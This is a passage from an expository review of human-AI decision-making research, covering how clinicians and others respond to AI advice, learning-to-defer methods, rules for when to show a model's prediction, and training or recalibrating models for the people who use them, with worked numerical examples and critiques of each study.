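In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania graded 223 breasts on mammograms. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with a commercial AI's output and their own earlier grades. They changed the grade in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 brought the grade closer to the one two experts had agreed on, and 80 took it further away.

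That is a better ratio than in the pathology experiment, where harmful changes across the cut-off outnumbered helpful ones. The largest gain was in spotting suspicious cases. Of the breasts that the experts graded as suspicious enough to consider a biopsy, residents agreed on 72.0% before seeing the AI's output and 82.3% after. The study had no second reading without AI, so some of the changes may have come from looking again.

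The residents' confidence changed more than their grades did. It rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings only the confidence changed, and for 271 of these the residents said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement. Deciding first does not protect a resident from false reassurance when her grade is wrong and the AI agrees with it.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each judged images from three examinations of arm and hand bones, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations (57%), close to the wildlife model's accuracy on its deferred photographs.

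When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose from 44.3% to 57.3% and qualified radiographers' from 50.5% to 65.2%. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. These are net changes, so we can't tell how many answers switched in each direction. On net, students corrected about 23% of their initial mistakes when the AI was right and lost about 16% of their initially correct answers when it was wrong. For qualified radiographers, the figures were 30% and 6%. The qualified group was apparently better at telling good advice from bad, and an expert needs that ability to benefit from a prediction on a deferred case.

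The gains are probably overstated, however. The starting figures come from judgements of single images, and the final ones from judgements of whole examinations, after participants had seen every view. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra views. Participants also worked on their own devices, and 43% used a phone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

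When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, members of the public switched to its answer about 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and attitudes to AI. Some participants had already given the same wrong answer, so the rates must have been higher among cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants in both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of all trials. The number of trials suggests that this count includes people whose first answer was already right, so it doesn't necessarily mean that participants were stubborn. If half the advice was right, participants in each group switched their answer in response to about one in ten pieces of right advice. The cadets therefore avoided more bad advice without following noticeably less good advice.

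The cadets also switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% when testing was still under way). The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Military training may explain this difference between the groups, but so may selection or the cadets' greater familiarity with AI, since they answered in 2025 and the public in 2022.

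### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, argue that radiologists and AI should mostly stop working on the same judgement. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release about their editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, which supports his claim.

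They propose three ways to divide the work. In the first, the AI prepares the background, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist reads the images and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest go to both. A hospital could combine these, for instance by having an AI review chest X-rays first overnight and having residents read first when they are being taught.

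Separation goes further than deciding first, because the radiologist never has to weigh the model's diagnosis against her own. But she also loses any benefit from comparing the two. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 7 points higher after seeing the AI's opinion. An advocate of separation could reply that the AI alone scored at least as well, so it could have handled those cases without the physicians.

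That reply assumes that an AI can safely take cases on its own. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 perspective article in a radiology journal, argues that medicine should give up on fully autonomous AI and build systems that support clinicians' judgement. Its example is AMIE, a Google DeepMind system that outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations, but only in a text-based test with no real patients. This objection applies mainly to allocating whole cases, since a radiologist still interprets the images in the other two arrangements.

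The AI's errors can still affect the expert when the two do separate tasks. If the AI's summary omits a patient's earlier cancer, the radiologist may misread the film without seeing a diagnosis from the AI. She may also be less likely to open the full record, a risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues raised about summaries for hotline workers. Dividing whole cases between the AI and the expert is similar to learning to defer and shares its difficulties, including how an unusual mix of cases affects the people who read them.

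Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patients' outcomes before hospitals widely adopt any of this. The Swedish screening trial can't show whether dividing cases is enough, because its radiologists also saw the AI's output. A hospital also has to decide whether the radiologist or the AI goes first on the cases Rajpurkar and Topol would still give to both.

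## Learning which cases to show the prediction on

A system can choose, for each film, whether to show the radiologist the model's prediction, instead of having her decide first on every film. Since it already chooses whether to ask her at all, it then has three options: let the model decide, ask her without showing the prediction, or ask her and show it. Agarwal and colleagues chose among these options for radiologists using little more than the model's probability. Other methods learn part or all of the choice from past decisions and other recorded information about the case.

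### Three options for each case

Let m(x) be the chance that the model is wrong on case x, r₀(x) the chance that the expert is wrong unaided, and r₁(x) the chance that she is wrong after seeing the prediction. The best option is the one with the lowest figure. In this invented table, each option wins once:

| Film | Model decides | Expert, prediction hidden | Expert, prediction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
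| Clear lungs | **2%** | 6% | 3% |
| Shadow beside an old scar | 40% | **15%** | 22% |
| Shadow behind the heart | 20% | 22% | **14%** |

The radiologist usually recognises an old scar, but she doubts herself when the model predicts "pneumonia". She and the model tend to miss different things behind the heart, where she accepts most of its correct predictions and still catches some of its wrong ones.

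Ordinary learning to defer compares only the first two columns of figures. It would let the model decide the film with the shadow behind the heart, because the model's error of 20% is lower than the radiologist's 22% when she works alone. But the error on that film is lowest when she decides after seeing the model's prediction. Adding this third option can therefore change who decides a case as well as what the expert sees. If the three kinds of film are equally common, ordinary learning to defer has an average error of 12.3%, and choosing among all three options lowers it to 10.3%.

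A designer can also account for the expert's time by adding the same penalty to both of the expert's columns. This makes automation more attractive but doesn't affect the choice between showing and hiding the prediction.

### The value of showing

The choice between showing and hiding depends on the value of showing:

$$V(x)=r_0(x)-r_1(x)$$

Showing the prediction raises accuracy by 8 percentage points for the shadow behind the heart and lowers it by 7 points for the shadow beside the scar. For each kind of case, this change equals p·g − (1 − p)·l, which earlier sections averaged over all deferred cases.

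In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) build a method around this quantity, which they call the value of information. In their setting a person always makes the decision, so the system chooses only whether to show the prediction. They measure the value on people's actual decisions, so it can be negative, whereas for an ideal Bayesian it never is.

Suppose a rule d(x) equals 1 when the system shows the prediction and 0 when it hides it. The average error is then

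$$\mathbb{E}[r_0(x)]-\mathbb{E}[d(x)\,V(x)]$$

Showing the prediction on a case lowers the total by V(x), or raises it if V(x) is negative. If there is no limit on how often the system can show predictions, the best rule is to show them whenever V(x) is above zero. If it can show them on at most a share B of cases, it should choose the cases with the highest V(x), leaving out any where V(x) isn't above zero. If B is 30% and V(x) is positive on half the cases, the system shows the prediction on the top 30%. If V(x) is positive on only 20% of cases, it shows the prediction on just that 20%.

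A budget makes sense when the extra information is a second scan or a laboratory test. Showing a prediction the model has already made takes almost no extra resources, so the threshold for showing it is normally zero.

### What the data must look like

Nobody can see how the same person would have decided the same case for the first time both with and without the prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the value by comparing different people, and prove that this works under five assumptions:

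- Once the recorded facts of the case are taken into account, whether the prediction was shown has nothing to do with how likely the decision was to be wrong. Showing it at random ensures this. A log in which radiologists opened the prediction only when they were worried would break it.
- Every kind of case turns up both with the prediction shown and with it hidden.
- The errors in the data are the ones that people make under the display the system will actually use.
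- A person's decision depends only on what she sees for that case, and not on what she saw for others.
- The people who decided with the prediction and those who decided without it come from the same population.

The earlier experiments on trust and on unusual mixes of cases cast doubt on whether each decision is independent of the others. The deployed display can also differ from the one used to collect the data. Researchers often measure r₀ on people who never see a model, but a deployed system that hides a prediction usually shows a notice instead. Clinicians missed more treatments after such a notice than they did without AI.

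The simplest way to estimate V(x) is to train one model to predict people's errors without the display and another to predict their errors with it, then take the difference. Giacchetta and colleagues' ClassWise method refines this by treating each possible true answer separately. To see why that can help, suppose that people working alone miss 20% of fraudulent emails and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones, and that seeing the prediction swaps these two rates. Showing the prediction then cuts the expected error from 17% to 13% for an email with a 70% chance of being fraudulent, but raises it from 13% to 17% for one with a 30% chance.

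### How much harm a mistaken rule can do

Since V(x) is only an estimate, the system will sometimes show predictions that do harm. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that, compared with never showing anything, the rule can raise the average error by at most

$$\sqrt{\hat B}\;\lVert\varepsilon\rVert-\hat\lambda\,\hat B$$

Here B̂ is the share of cases on which the rule shows the prediction, ‖ε‖ is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated values, and λ̂ is the threshold, the lowest estimated value at which the rule shows the prediction. If the rule shows predictions on a quarter of cases with a threshold of zero, and the estimates are typically off by 8 points, the average error can rise by at most 4 points. Raising the threshold to 5 points, with the same share shown, lowers that limit to 2.75 points.

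The bound shrinks as the rule shows fewer predictions, because mistakes about hidden predictions can't do worse than never showing any. But the guarantee is weak. In this example, it rules out harm only if every displayed prediction has an estimated value of at least 16 points. A designer also doesn't know ‖ε‖, because calculating it requires the true values.

### Why the model's uncertainty is the wrong criterion

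A model's uncertainty is not enough to decide when to show its prediction, even if using it may seem simpler, because uncertainty indicates how hard a case is but not whether the prediction will improve the expert's decision.

Suppose the model is 60% likely to be right on each of two films, and the radiologist adopts its answer in 30% of disagreements. Working alone, she would be right 95% of the time on the first film and 50% on the second. By the formula s(p − a) from the section on deferred cases, showing her the prediction lowers her accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on the first film and raises it by 3 on the second. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would treat both films the same, because the model is equally uncertain about each.

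A rule that ranks cases by uncertainty also has no natural stopping point. Uncertainty is never negative, so the rule will show predictions on as many cases as the budget allows, even if showing them does harm on most of those cases.

Showing only the model's confident predictions isn't always the right policy. In the radiology experiment, mid-range predictions did harm, but in the fact-checking experiment, people who saw mid-range probabilities did about as well as those who didn't. How the model's uncertainty affects the value of showing its prediction depends on the people and the display, so designers have to measure it.

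### Results on emails and images

Giacchetta and colleagues first tested their method on previously recorded decisions. In one dataset, 300 people had each judged 20 emails from a set of 1,000 real ones, some of them fraudulent. Researchers had randomly assigned people to see a model's prediction or not. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. ClassWise did best with a budget of 30%, reaching about 81% accuracy. A rule based on uncertainty never did better than hiding every prediction.

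The test set had only 200 emails, so the 2-point gain over never showing the prediction amounts to about four emails. The 30% budget also looks best only once the test results are known.

At larger budgets, accuracy fell and levelled off at about 78%, because the method wrongly estimated that some harmful predictions would help. In theory, extra budget can't reduce accuracy, because the rule doesn't have to use it. If showing a prediction uses no resources, the large-budget result is the relevant one. At large budgets, the learned rule beat showing every prediction but was no better than showing none.

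The other dataset contained 1,200 distorted photographs, which people sorted into 16 categories. Help came as a prediction set, a short list of candidate answers, which raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The learned rule overtook full display at a budget of 70% and peaked at about 86% with a budget of 90%. There is little to gain from choosing where to give help when it is nearly always useful. At budgets of 80% or more, the uncertainty rule did about as well as the learned rule.

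The decisions with and without the list came from two separate studies, so the two groups might have differed in skill. To check, the researchers looked at trials where the list contained all 16 categories and so gave no information. People were right on 77.1% of those trials, compared with 76.5% for people who judged the same images without a list. This suggests that the groups were similar in skill but doesn't prove it.

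### When people did not ask for the help

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 lay participants in total. Each person classified 20 emails or 20 images and could get help on at most 6 or at most 14 of them. Half the participants decided when to ask for help, and ClassWise decided for the others.

| | Emails, person asks | Emails, rule decides | Images, person asks | Images, rule decides |
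|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Followed the advice | 96% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The rule improved accuracy on images, but the small difference on emails could easily be due to chance. On emails, people were clearly less likely to follow advice they hadn't asked for. This hurt their accuracy, because the advice on the selected emails was wrong only about 6% of the time.

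The researchers suggest that people think less of help they did not choose. Another explanation is that people ask for advice when they have no firm opinion, so they naturally take the answer they are given. By contrast, the rule also gave advice to people who had already made up their minds. The studies can't separate these explanations.

If the model had decided every email on which the rule showed its answer, accuracy on emails would have been 85% instead of 82%. This method doesn't include the option of letting the model decide. A system with that third option might have automated many of these emails.

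The rule's advantage on images may come from giving more help rather than from choosing better where to give it. Under the larger limit, the rule gave help on 14 images, while people asked for it on 6 on average. The researchers had told people that ties for a bonus would go to whoever asked less, which gave them a reason to hold back. No group received help on randomly chosen images, and no group always or never received help, so the studies don't show that the rule would beat those simpler policies with live participants.

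People also often asked for help on different cases from those the rule would have chosen. For images, 40% of requests under the smaller limit matched the rule's choices, compared with the 30% expected if people had asked at random. For emails, the figures were 31% and 25%.

When the rule withheld help, participants read that the AI system had determined that assistance "is not required". Some may have taken this to mean the item was easy, although the rule withholds predictions that would do harm as well as those that would make no difference.

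### Advising when the algorithm is likely to be closer

One approach is to show the prediction when the model is likely to be more accurate than the person. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried this with 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers, who estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. The workers always gave their own estimate first. A learned policy then used the case and both estimates, the worker's and the algorithm's, to determine whether to show the algorithm's.

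The researchers trained the policy on 6,250 earlier estimates from people working without the algorithm. Each training example recorded whether the algorithm or the person had been closer to the outcome. The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't require data on decisions made with the display.

On a score where 1 is perfect and large errors count heavily, workers averaged 0.719 with no advice, 0.755 with advice on random cases, 0.770 with advice on every case and 0.781 with the learned policy. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The learned policy outperformed constant advice while advising on only 37% of cases. But the gain is small, and the task leaves little room for skill. About 30% of defendants in the full dataset broke their terms, so someone who answered "30%" for everyone would score about 0.79.

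A policy based on which estimate will turn out closer can also make the wrong choice about what to show. Suppose a worker puts a defendant's risk at 0%, the algorithm puts it at 30%, and 30% is correct. Seven times out of ten, the defendant keeps to the terms and the worker's estimate turns out closer, so the policy will tend to hide the algorithm's estimate. Yet adopting that estimate would raise the worker's expected score from 0.70 to 0.79, because 0% is far off the other three times. A rule based on the value of showing the estimate would take the size of the errors into account and show it.

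The results are consistent with this problem. If any estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", workers with the learned policy missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% for workers who always saw the algorithm's estimate. Workers with the learned policy also wrongly rated fewer of the other defendants as high risk, 23% compared with 38%.

Noti and Chen also found a "scarcity effect". Among workers who received advice at random, those who happened to receive it less often followed it more closely. If this holds elsewhere, a person's response to one prediction depends on how many others they see, so designers can't treat decisions as independent. Nor can they expect r₁ measured when every prediction is shown to stay the same once the system shows predictions only occasionally.

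*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) presents TeamRules, an algorithm that gives advice only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the person will accept it. This avoids wasting people's time on advice they would probably reject. But someone prone to automation bias may readily accept bad advice too, so advice they are likely to accept may not help them.

### A separate policy for each person

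Giacchetta and colleagues estimate the value of showing the prediction to an average member of a group. An average can hide large differences between members, as in the earlier example where some radiologists always switch to the model's answer and others never do.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, learn a policy for each person while she works. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no information about her. For each new case, it estimates her error with each kind of help, including none, and usually picks the kind with the lowest estimate. It sometimes tries a kind it has less data on, in case that one is better. One version bases its estimates on how she did on the most similar cases so far.

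Eighty people from Prolific did an image task using the tool or a comparison policy. They could get a model's prediction, other people's opinions or no help. The researchers had distorted some types of image so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. After 100 images, the version based on similar cases led to fewer errors than every comparison policy, including one learned for the whole group, but only about five people used each policy.

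In the other task, people answered school and university questions, and the help was a 2022 language model's answers. Most people did better on nearly everything when they saw those answers, and Modiste did no better than always showing them. It did learn to hide the answers to mathematics questions from some people who were good at mathematics. A personalized policy is useful only if different cases or people need different help, and the image task was designed so that they did.

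Modiste also needs immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, which radiologists seldom get. It learns separately for each person, so it starts again with every new user and will give the wrong kind of help on some early cases.

### Choosing the expert and the advice together

A hospital may have several experts and several kinds of advice it could show them. In learning to defer with advice, which Montreuil and colleagues introduced, the best rule first finds the advice with the lowest expected error plus cost for each expert, counting "no advice" as an option. It then adds each expert's fee and picks the expert with the lowest total.

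Suppose a resident misreads 25% of a certain kind of film when working alone and 12% when she sees the prediction. A consultant misreads 15% alone and 17% with the prediction. The consultant is more accurate unaided, but the best choice is to give these films to the resident and show her the prediction, even if both readers cost the same.

Training a system to find this rule is harder than stating it. The system needs a smooth loss that a computer can minimise. One obvious construction takes a loss for choosing the expert and a loss for choosing the advice, and multiplies them. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can pick the wrong expert however much data the system has. Their example uses these expected costs:

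| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best choice is Expert 1 without advice, at a cost of 0.10. But if the losses are exponential, the product method rates an expert who costs u without advice and v with it by

$$\min_t\big[u\,e^{-t}+v\,e^{t}\big]=2\sqrt{uv}$$

where t is the score that decides whether she gets advice. Expert 1's rating is 2√0.09 = 0.60 and Expert 2's is 2√0.04 = 0.40. Lower is better, so the system sends the case to Expert 2 and doubles the cost. It correctly works out that Expert 1 should not get advice, yet the high cost of advising her still counts against her. Expert 1 resembles a radiologist who reads very well alone and whom the display misleads badly. The product method would avoid the very person for whom hiding the prediction works best.

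The proposed remedy estimates the expected error of each combination of expert and advice separately. It first learns how often one expert working without advice, called the reference, is wrong on each kind of case. For every other combination, it learns the error rate when the reference is right and the error rate when she is wrong, then averages the two, weighted by how often she is right or wrong. If a combination is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, and she is wrong on 20% of such cases, its expected error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The system then adds the fees and picks the combination with the lowest total, so an option that nobody would use can't affect the result.

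This also makes better use of incomplete data, because a training record with no advice still shows whether the reference was right. In a simulation, each kind of advice was available on a quarter of the records, and the reference's errors helped predict the others'. The method cut the variance of the estimates by 47.5% compared with using only the records that had the advice.

All the experts in the experiments were models. For checking factual claims, they were two Qwen3 language models and a smaller text classifier, and the advice was retrieved passages. For detecting fraud, they were three standard classifiers, and the advice was extra data about the transaction. At the penalties for using advice that the researchers highlight, the new method had a slightly lower average loss than a standard alternative that treats every combination of expert and advice as a separate option. Its loss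 was 0.576 compared with 0.584 on claims, and 0.253 compared with 0.258 on fraud.

The method needs the decision-maker's unaided answer on every training case. A human expert could give this answer by deciding before she sees the prediction, but committing to an answer may change how she then responds to the prediction. Using models instead of people avoids this, the main difficulty with people. Researchers can run a classifier on a transaction without the extra data and then again with it, and the first run doesn't affect the second.

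### Telling the effect of deferral from the effect of the display

A designer also needs to check whether a system in use helps. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) treats deferral as an intervention and estimates how much it changes accuracy on the deferred cases. If the hospital stores the model's predictions on those cases, it can compare each prediction with the expert's decision. How much deferral helps depends heavily on how the system picks the cases. In one set of results, as the cutoff for deferral rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimated gain in accuracy rose from about 7 to 47 percentage points with one deferral method and fell from about 10 to 3 with another.

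If the expert saw the prediction, however, this comparison gives m(x) − r₁(x), which combines the effect of asking her with the effect of showing her the prediction. On the films with a shadow beside an old scar, the hospital would find that deferral cut the error from 40% to 22% and might be satisfied, without learning that hiding the prediction would have cut it to 15%.

To find that out, the hospital has to collect decisions from comparable experts on the same kinds of case, both with and without the display. The email dataset had both kinds of decision, but its 6,000 judgements included only about three per email in each condition, which helps explain why the estimated values were sometimes wrong.

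The amount of data needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. By a standard calculation, a hospital needs about 1,100 decisions with the prediction and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an average expert's error rate from 25% to 20% on one kind of case.

The hospital could collect these decisions after deployment by taking a small share of deferred films and choosing at random, for each one, whether to show the prediction. Some of those patients would get the worse option, but nobody yet knows which option that is. If the hospital defers 1,000 such films a month and randomises 100 of them, collecting enough decisions would take almost two years.

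## Training the model for the expert who will see its output

A rule for when to show a prediction, such as the one Giacchetta and colleagues learn, leaves the model unchanged. A designer can also train the model for the expert who will use it, trading accuracy on cases where the expert doesn't need help for accuracy on cases where she does. The goal is usually complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either alone.

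Training a model for an expert can mean two things. Some researchers train it for a system that divides cases between model and expert, and they treat the expert's answers as fixed. Others train it to advise an expert who makes every decision, so they need a theory of how she responds to advice.

### Taking the cases that people get wrong

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models for dividing cases. For each case, their system either answers by itself or pays a cost c to ask a person. Training aims to maximise

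$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(x)\,(u(y,h)-c)+(1-q(x))\,u(y,m(x))\big]$$

Here q(x) is 1 if the system asks the person, and u is the value of an answer, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. This is the system risk rewritten as a gain, with a deduction for the expert's time.

The usual approach is to make the model as accurate as possible and then work out when to consult an expert. Wilder and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, trained the model together with the rule for consulting the expert, so that the model can specialise in the cases it handles without the expert.

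They tested this on volunteers' labels for images of galaxies and on pathologists' readings of lymph-node slides, which can show whether breast cancer has spread. In one family of methods, training the two parts together cut the total loss (errors plus a penalty for asking the expert) on galaxies by an average of 39% with the simplest networks and about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average cuts were 4.5% with the simplest networks and at most about 2% with larger ones. Simple networks gain most because they can't be accurate on every image, and training the parts together focuses them on the images where their accuracy matters most.

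Joint training shifted the model's errors toward slides that the pathologists read well. About 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained model got them all right. The jointly trained model made more mistakes than the separately trained one on another group, which the pathologists read almost perfectly. However, the first group had only about 13 of the 127 slides, and the overall loss fell by just 2%.

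This objective keeps the fixed-expert assumption. The expert's answer h comes from a log, and changing the model or the rule for asking never changes it. That is reasonable if the pathologist never sees the model's output. If a hospital shows it to her, she will see extra wrong predictions on the slides she would have read correctly.

Hiding the model's output from the expert may not be enough either, because training also changes which cases she receives. Pesenti and colleagues retrained deferral systems on galaxy images after removing many examples of one class. With one method, that class's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90%. Their participants, who also classified galaxies, did worse when the mix of classes was uneven, so a volunteer's recorded accuracy might no longer hold after the model is retrained.

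### People who accept confident advice

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put the expert's reaction into the objective. In their setting, she sees a recommendation and the model's confidence in it. She either accepts it without further thought or does the task herself. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and doing the task herself takes effort worth λ points. If she is right with probability a on her own, her best policy is to accept when the model's confidence is at least

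$$a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

The training maximises the team's average payoff, assuming that the expert follows this policy. Below the threshold, the model's accuracy doesn't matter because she ignores its answer.

In an invented example, β is 1, λ is 0.5 and a radiologist reads every film correctly when she tries. Her threshold is 75%, and each film she reads herself is worth half a point. Two models assess the same 100 films, and both state their confidence honestly:

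| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Films she accepts | 50, of which 48 right | 75, of which 69 right |
| Films she reads herself | 50 (model right on 36) | 25 (model right on 13) |
| Model's own accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| Points from accepted films | 46 | 63 |
| Points from films she reads | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 71 | 75.5 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, but the team scores higher with it because she has to read only half as many films. Model B lets 6 wrong answers through, compared with 2 for Model A, so its advantage is only the time it saves. The size of that advantage depends on how the hospital values her time. If each film she read took 0.3 points off the score instead of 0.5, Model A would be slightly ahead.

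Bansal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users who followed the policy exactly. They trained two types of model on each of six datasets, of which two were artificial, two concerned credit, one reoffending and one deaths in hospital. The new models beat ordinary ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the measure used in training. But users would have received fewer points with the new models in 9 of the 12, and the three improvements were all on artificial data. In one of those three, the model's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3% while users' average points rose from 0.593 to 0.654, which shows that a less accurate model can make a better team.

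Bansal and colleagues put the discrepancy down to a known problem in machine learning, that improving one measure of performance can worsen another. The arithmetic suggests a more specific cause. For an accepted answer, the training measure is

$$(1+\beta)\times(\text{probability the model gave the true answer})-\beta$$

Suppose β is 1 and a model is right on 80% of a set of films, giving each answer with 80% confidence. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it gave the same answers with 100% confidence, its score would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60. The radiologist would accept the same answers and receive the same points either way, so a model can raise its score just by becoming overconfident. The results fit this explanation. For deaths in hospital, the simpler model's score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

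The assumed user also has automation bias, at least when the model is confident. She never checks the model's confident answers, so she can't catch the mistakes among them. Bansal and colleagues warn that this policy can be dangerous in real settings.

### Cases where people doubt themselves

Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), started from the observation that people accept advice more often when they are unsure of their own answer. They assumed that a person adopts the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is at or below some threshold. Better advice can't fix her mistakes above the threshold, because she won't take it. Training should therefore concentrate on the cases where she would adopt the AI's answer.

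Designers rarely know the threshold, so the method weights each training case by the chance that the threshold is above the person's confidence C. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the weight is 1 − C. An image on which people are 90% confident then counts a quarter as much as one on which they are 60% confident.

A radiologist who is confidently wrong about some kind of film needs help with it but would ignore the model's advice. A system that divides cases between her and the model could assign those films to the model. A model that only advises her would help more by improving on films where she is unsure enough to take its advice. In simulations with poorly calibrated people, weighting training cases by the person's confidence worked better than weighting them by the person's accuracy.

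Mahmood and colleagues then tested the method on 130 Mechanical Turk workers. Few such methods have been tested on real users. Each worker classified 18 images of everyday objects and dog breeds. The researchers estimated confidence from how often people in a pilot study agreed about an image.

| | People alone | Standard AI alone | Adjusted AI alone | People with standard AI | People with adjusted AI |
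|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dog breeds | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The adjusted AI was 6 points less accurate than the standard one, but unlike the radiologist in the invented example, people were 7 points more accurate when they used the weaker model. They were also more accurate than people alone or either AI alone.

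The researchers had stopped training both AIs early, at about the accuracy of an unaided person, because a fully trained AI would have left people little to add. The figures for people alone come from the pilot study, which used different images. Oddly, people did better on objects with an AI that was 23 points worse at them. They may have noticed its poor answers and ignored them, or the workers in that group may have been more able.

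### When useful disagreement costs trust

An AI that is often wrong about churches and parachutes might lose its users' trust before it can help them with terriers. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build this worry into their theory of the user. When she is confident, she keeps her own answer. When she isn't, she adopts the AI's answer with probability

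$$r=1-(\text{share of her confident cases on which the AI disagrees with her})$$

Suppose a radiologist is right on half the films she is unsure about. One model is right on 80% of those films but disagrees with her on 40% of the films she is sure about, so she takes its advice on only 60% of the uncertain films and gets 68% of them right. A second model is right on 75% of the uncertain films but disagrees with her on only 10% of the films she is sure about, so she takes its advice on 90% of the uncertain films and gets 72.5% of them right.

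Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally can't be the best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. They propose training two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers where people are confident, and the other learns the true answers where people aren't. The system shows the more confident model's answer.

On the same kinds of images that Mahmood and colleagues used, simulated users were right 75.1% of the time with this pair, compared with 69.1% with a standard AI and 70.9% with a single model trained for the team. But the pair alone was right 82.6% of the time, so adding the simulated users lowered accuracy. The researchers had again stopped training early to keep each model near human accuracy, but they didn't limit the pair's combined accuracy. Some of the gain may therefore come from showing users a much more accurate AI.

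The only live data here don't support the assumption that people trust an AI less when it is wrong more often. If Mahmood and colleagues' participants adopted the AI's answer on a fixed share of the dog images, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy implies that they adopted about 60% of the standard AI's answers and 72% of the adjusted AI's, even though the adjusted AI was wrong on 37% of objects. But 18 images may be too few for participants to lose trust, and the estimate relies on unaided accuracy from other images.

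The method also leads users to trust the model because it repeats their own mistakes. If a radiologist is confident and wrong, a model trained to agree with her will tend to give the same wrong answer. She may well treat that agreement as a second opinion, even though it provides no information about the patient.

### Changing the confidence that people see

A designer can also leave the model's answers alone and change only the confidence displayed with them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the display that would make people's final answers most accurate. Their transformation is

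$$\log(\text{displayed odds})=k\,\log(\text{model's odds})+b$$

for whichever answer the model favours. It never changes the answer itself, and an honest display has k = 1 and b = 0.

Such a display could offset the way people distort a stated probability. Suppose a user halves the log-odds of any confidence she reads, so that 80% feels like 67%. If k is 2, the screen shows 94% instead of 80%, and 94% feels like 80%.

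To choose k and b, Vodrahalli and colleagues needed to predict how people respond to advice. They collected responses from about 250 people on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment and a person's level of income. Participants answered, saw the advice and could then revise their response, which they did only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would revise and another to predict by how much, then searched for the transformation with the best predicted results. The resulting transformation made the advice look much more confident, even when the model only slightly favored one answer.

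In simulations, the altered display raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly showed them either honest or altered confidence. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. British participants did only the two tasks with the most accurate advice, and their accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from both countries.

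The advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%, so anything that made people follow the advice more would probably have helped. On deferred cases, the expert should be more accurate than the model, so a display that exaggerates the model's confidence would push her towards the worse answer. The same method would have to understate the model's confidence on those cases. Its mathematics allows this, but the experiments didn't test it.

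Radiologists might not benefit from advice in this form, even if it is good. Giving the AI little weight partly protects them from counting the same evidence twice, and a more confident display would remove that protection.

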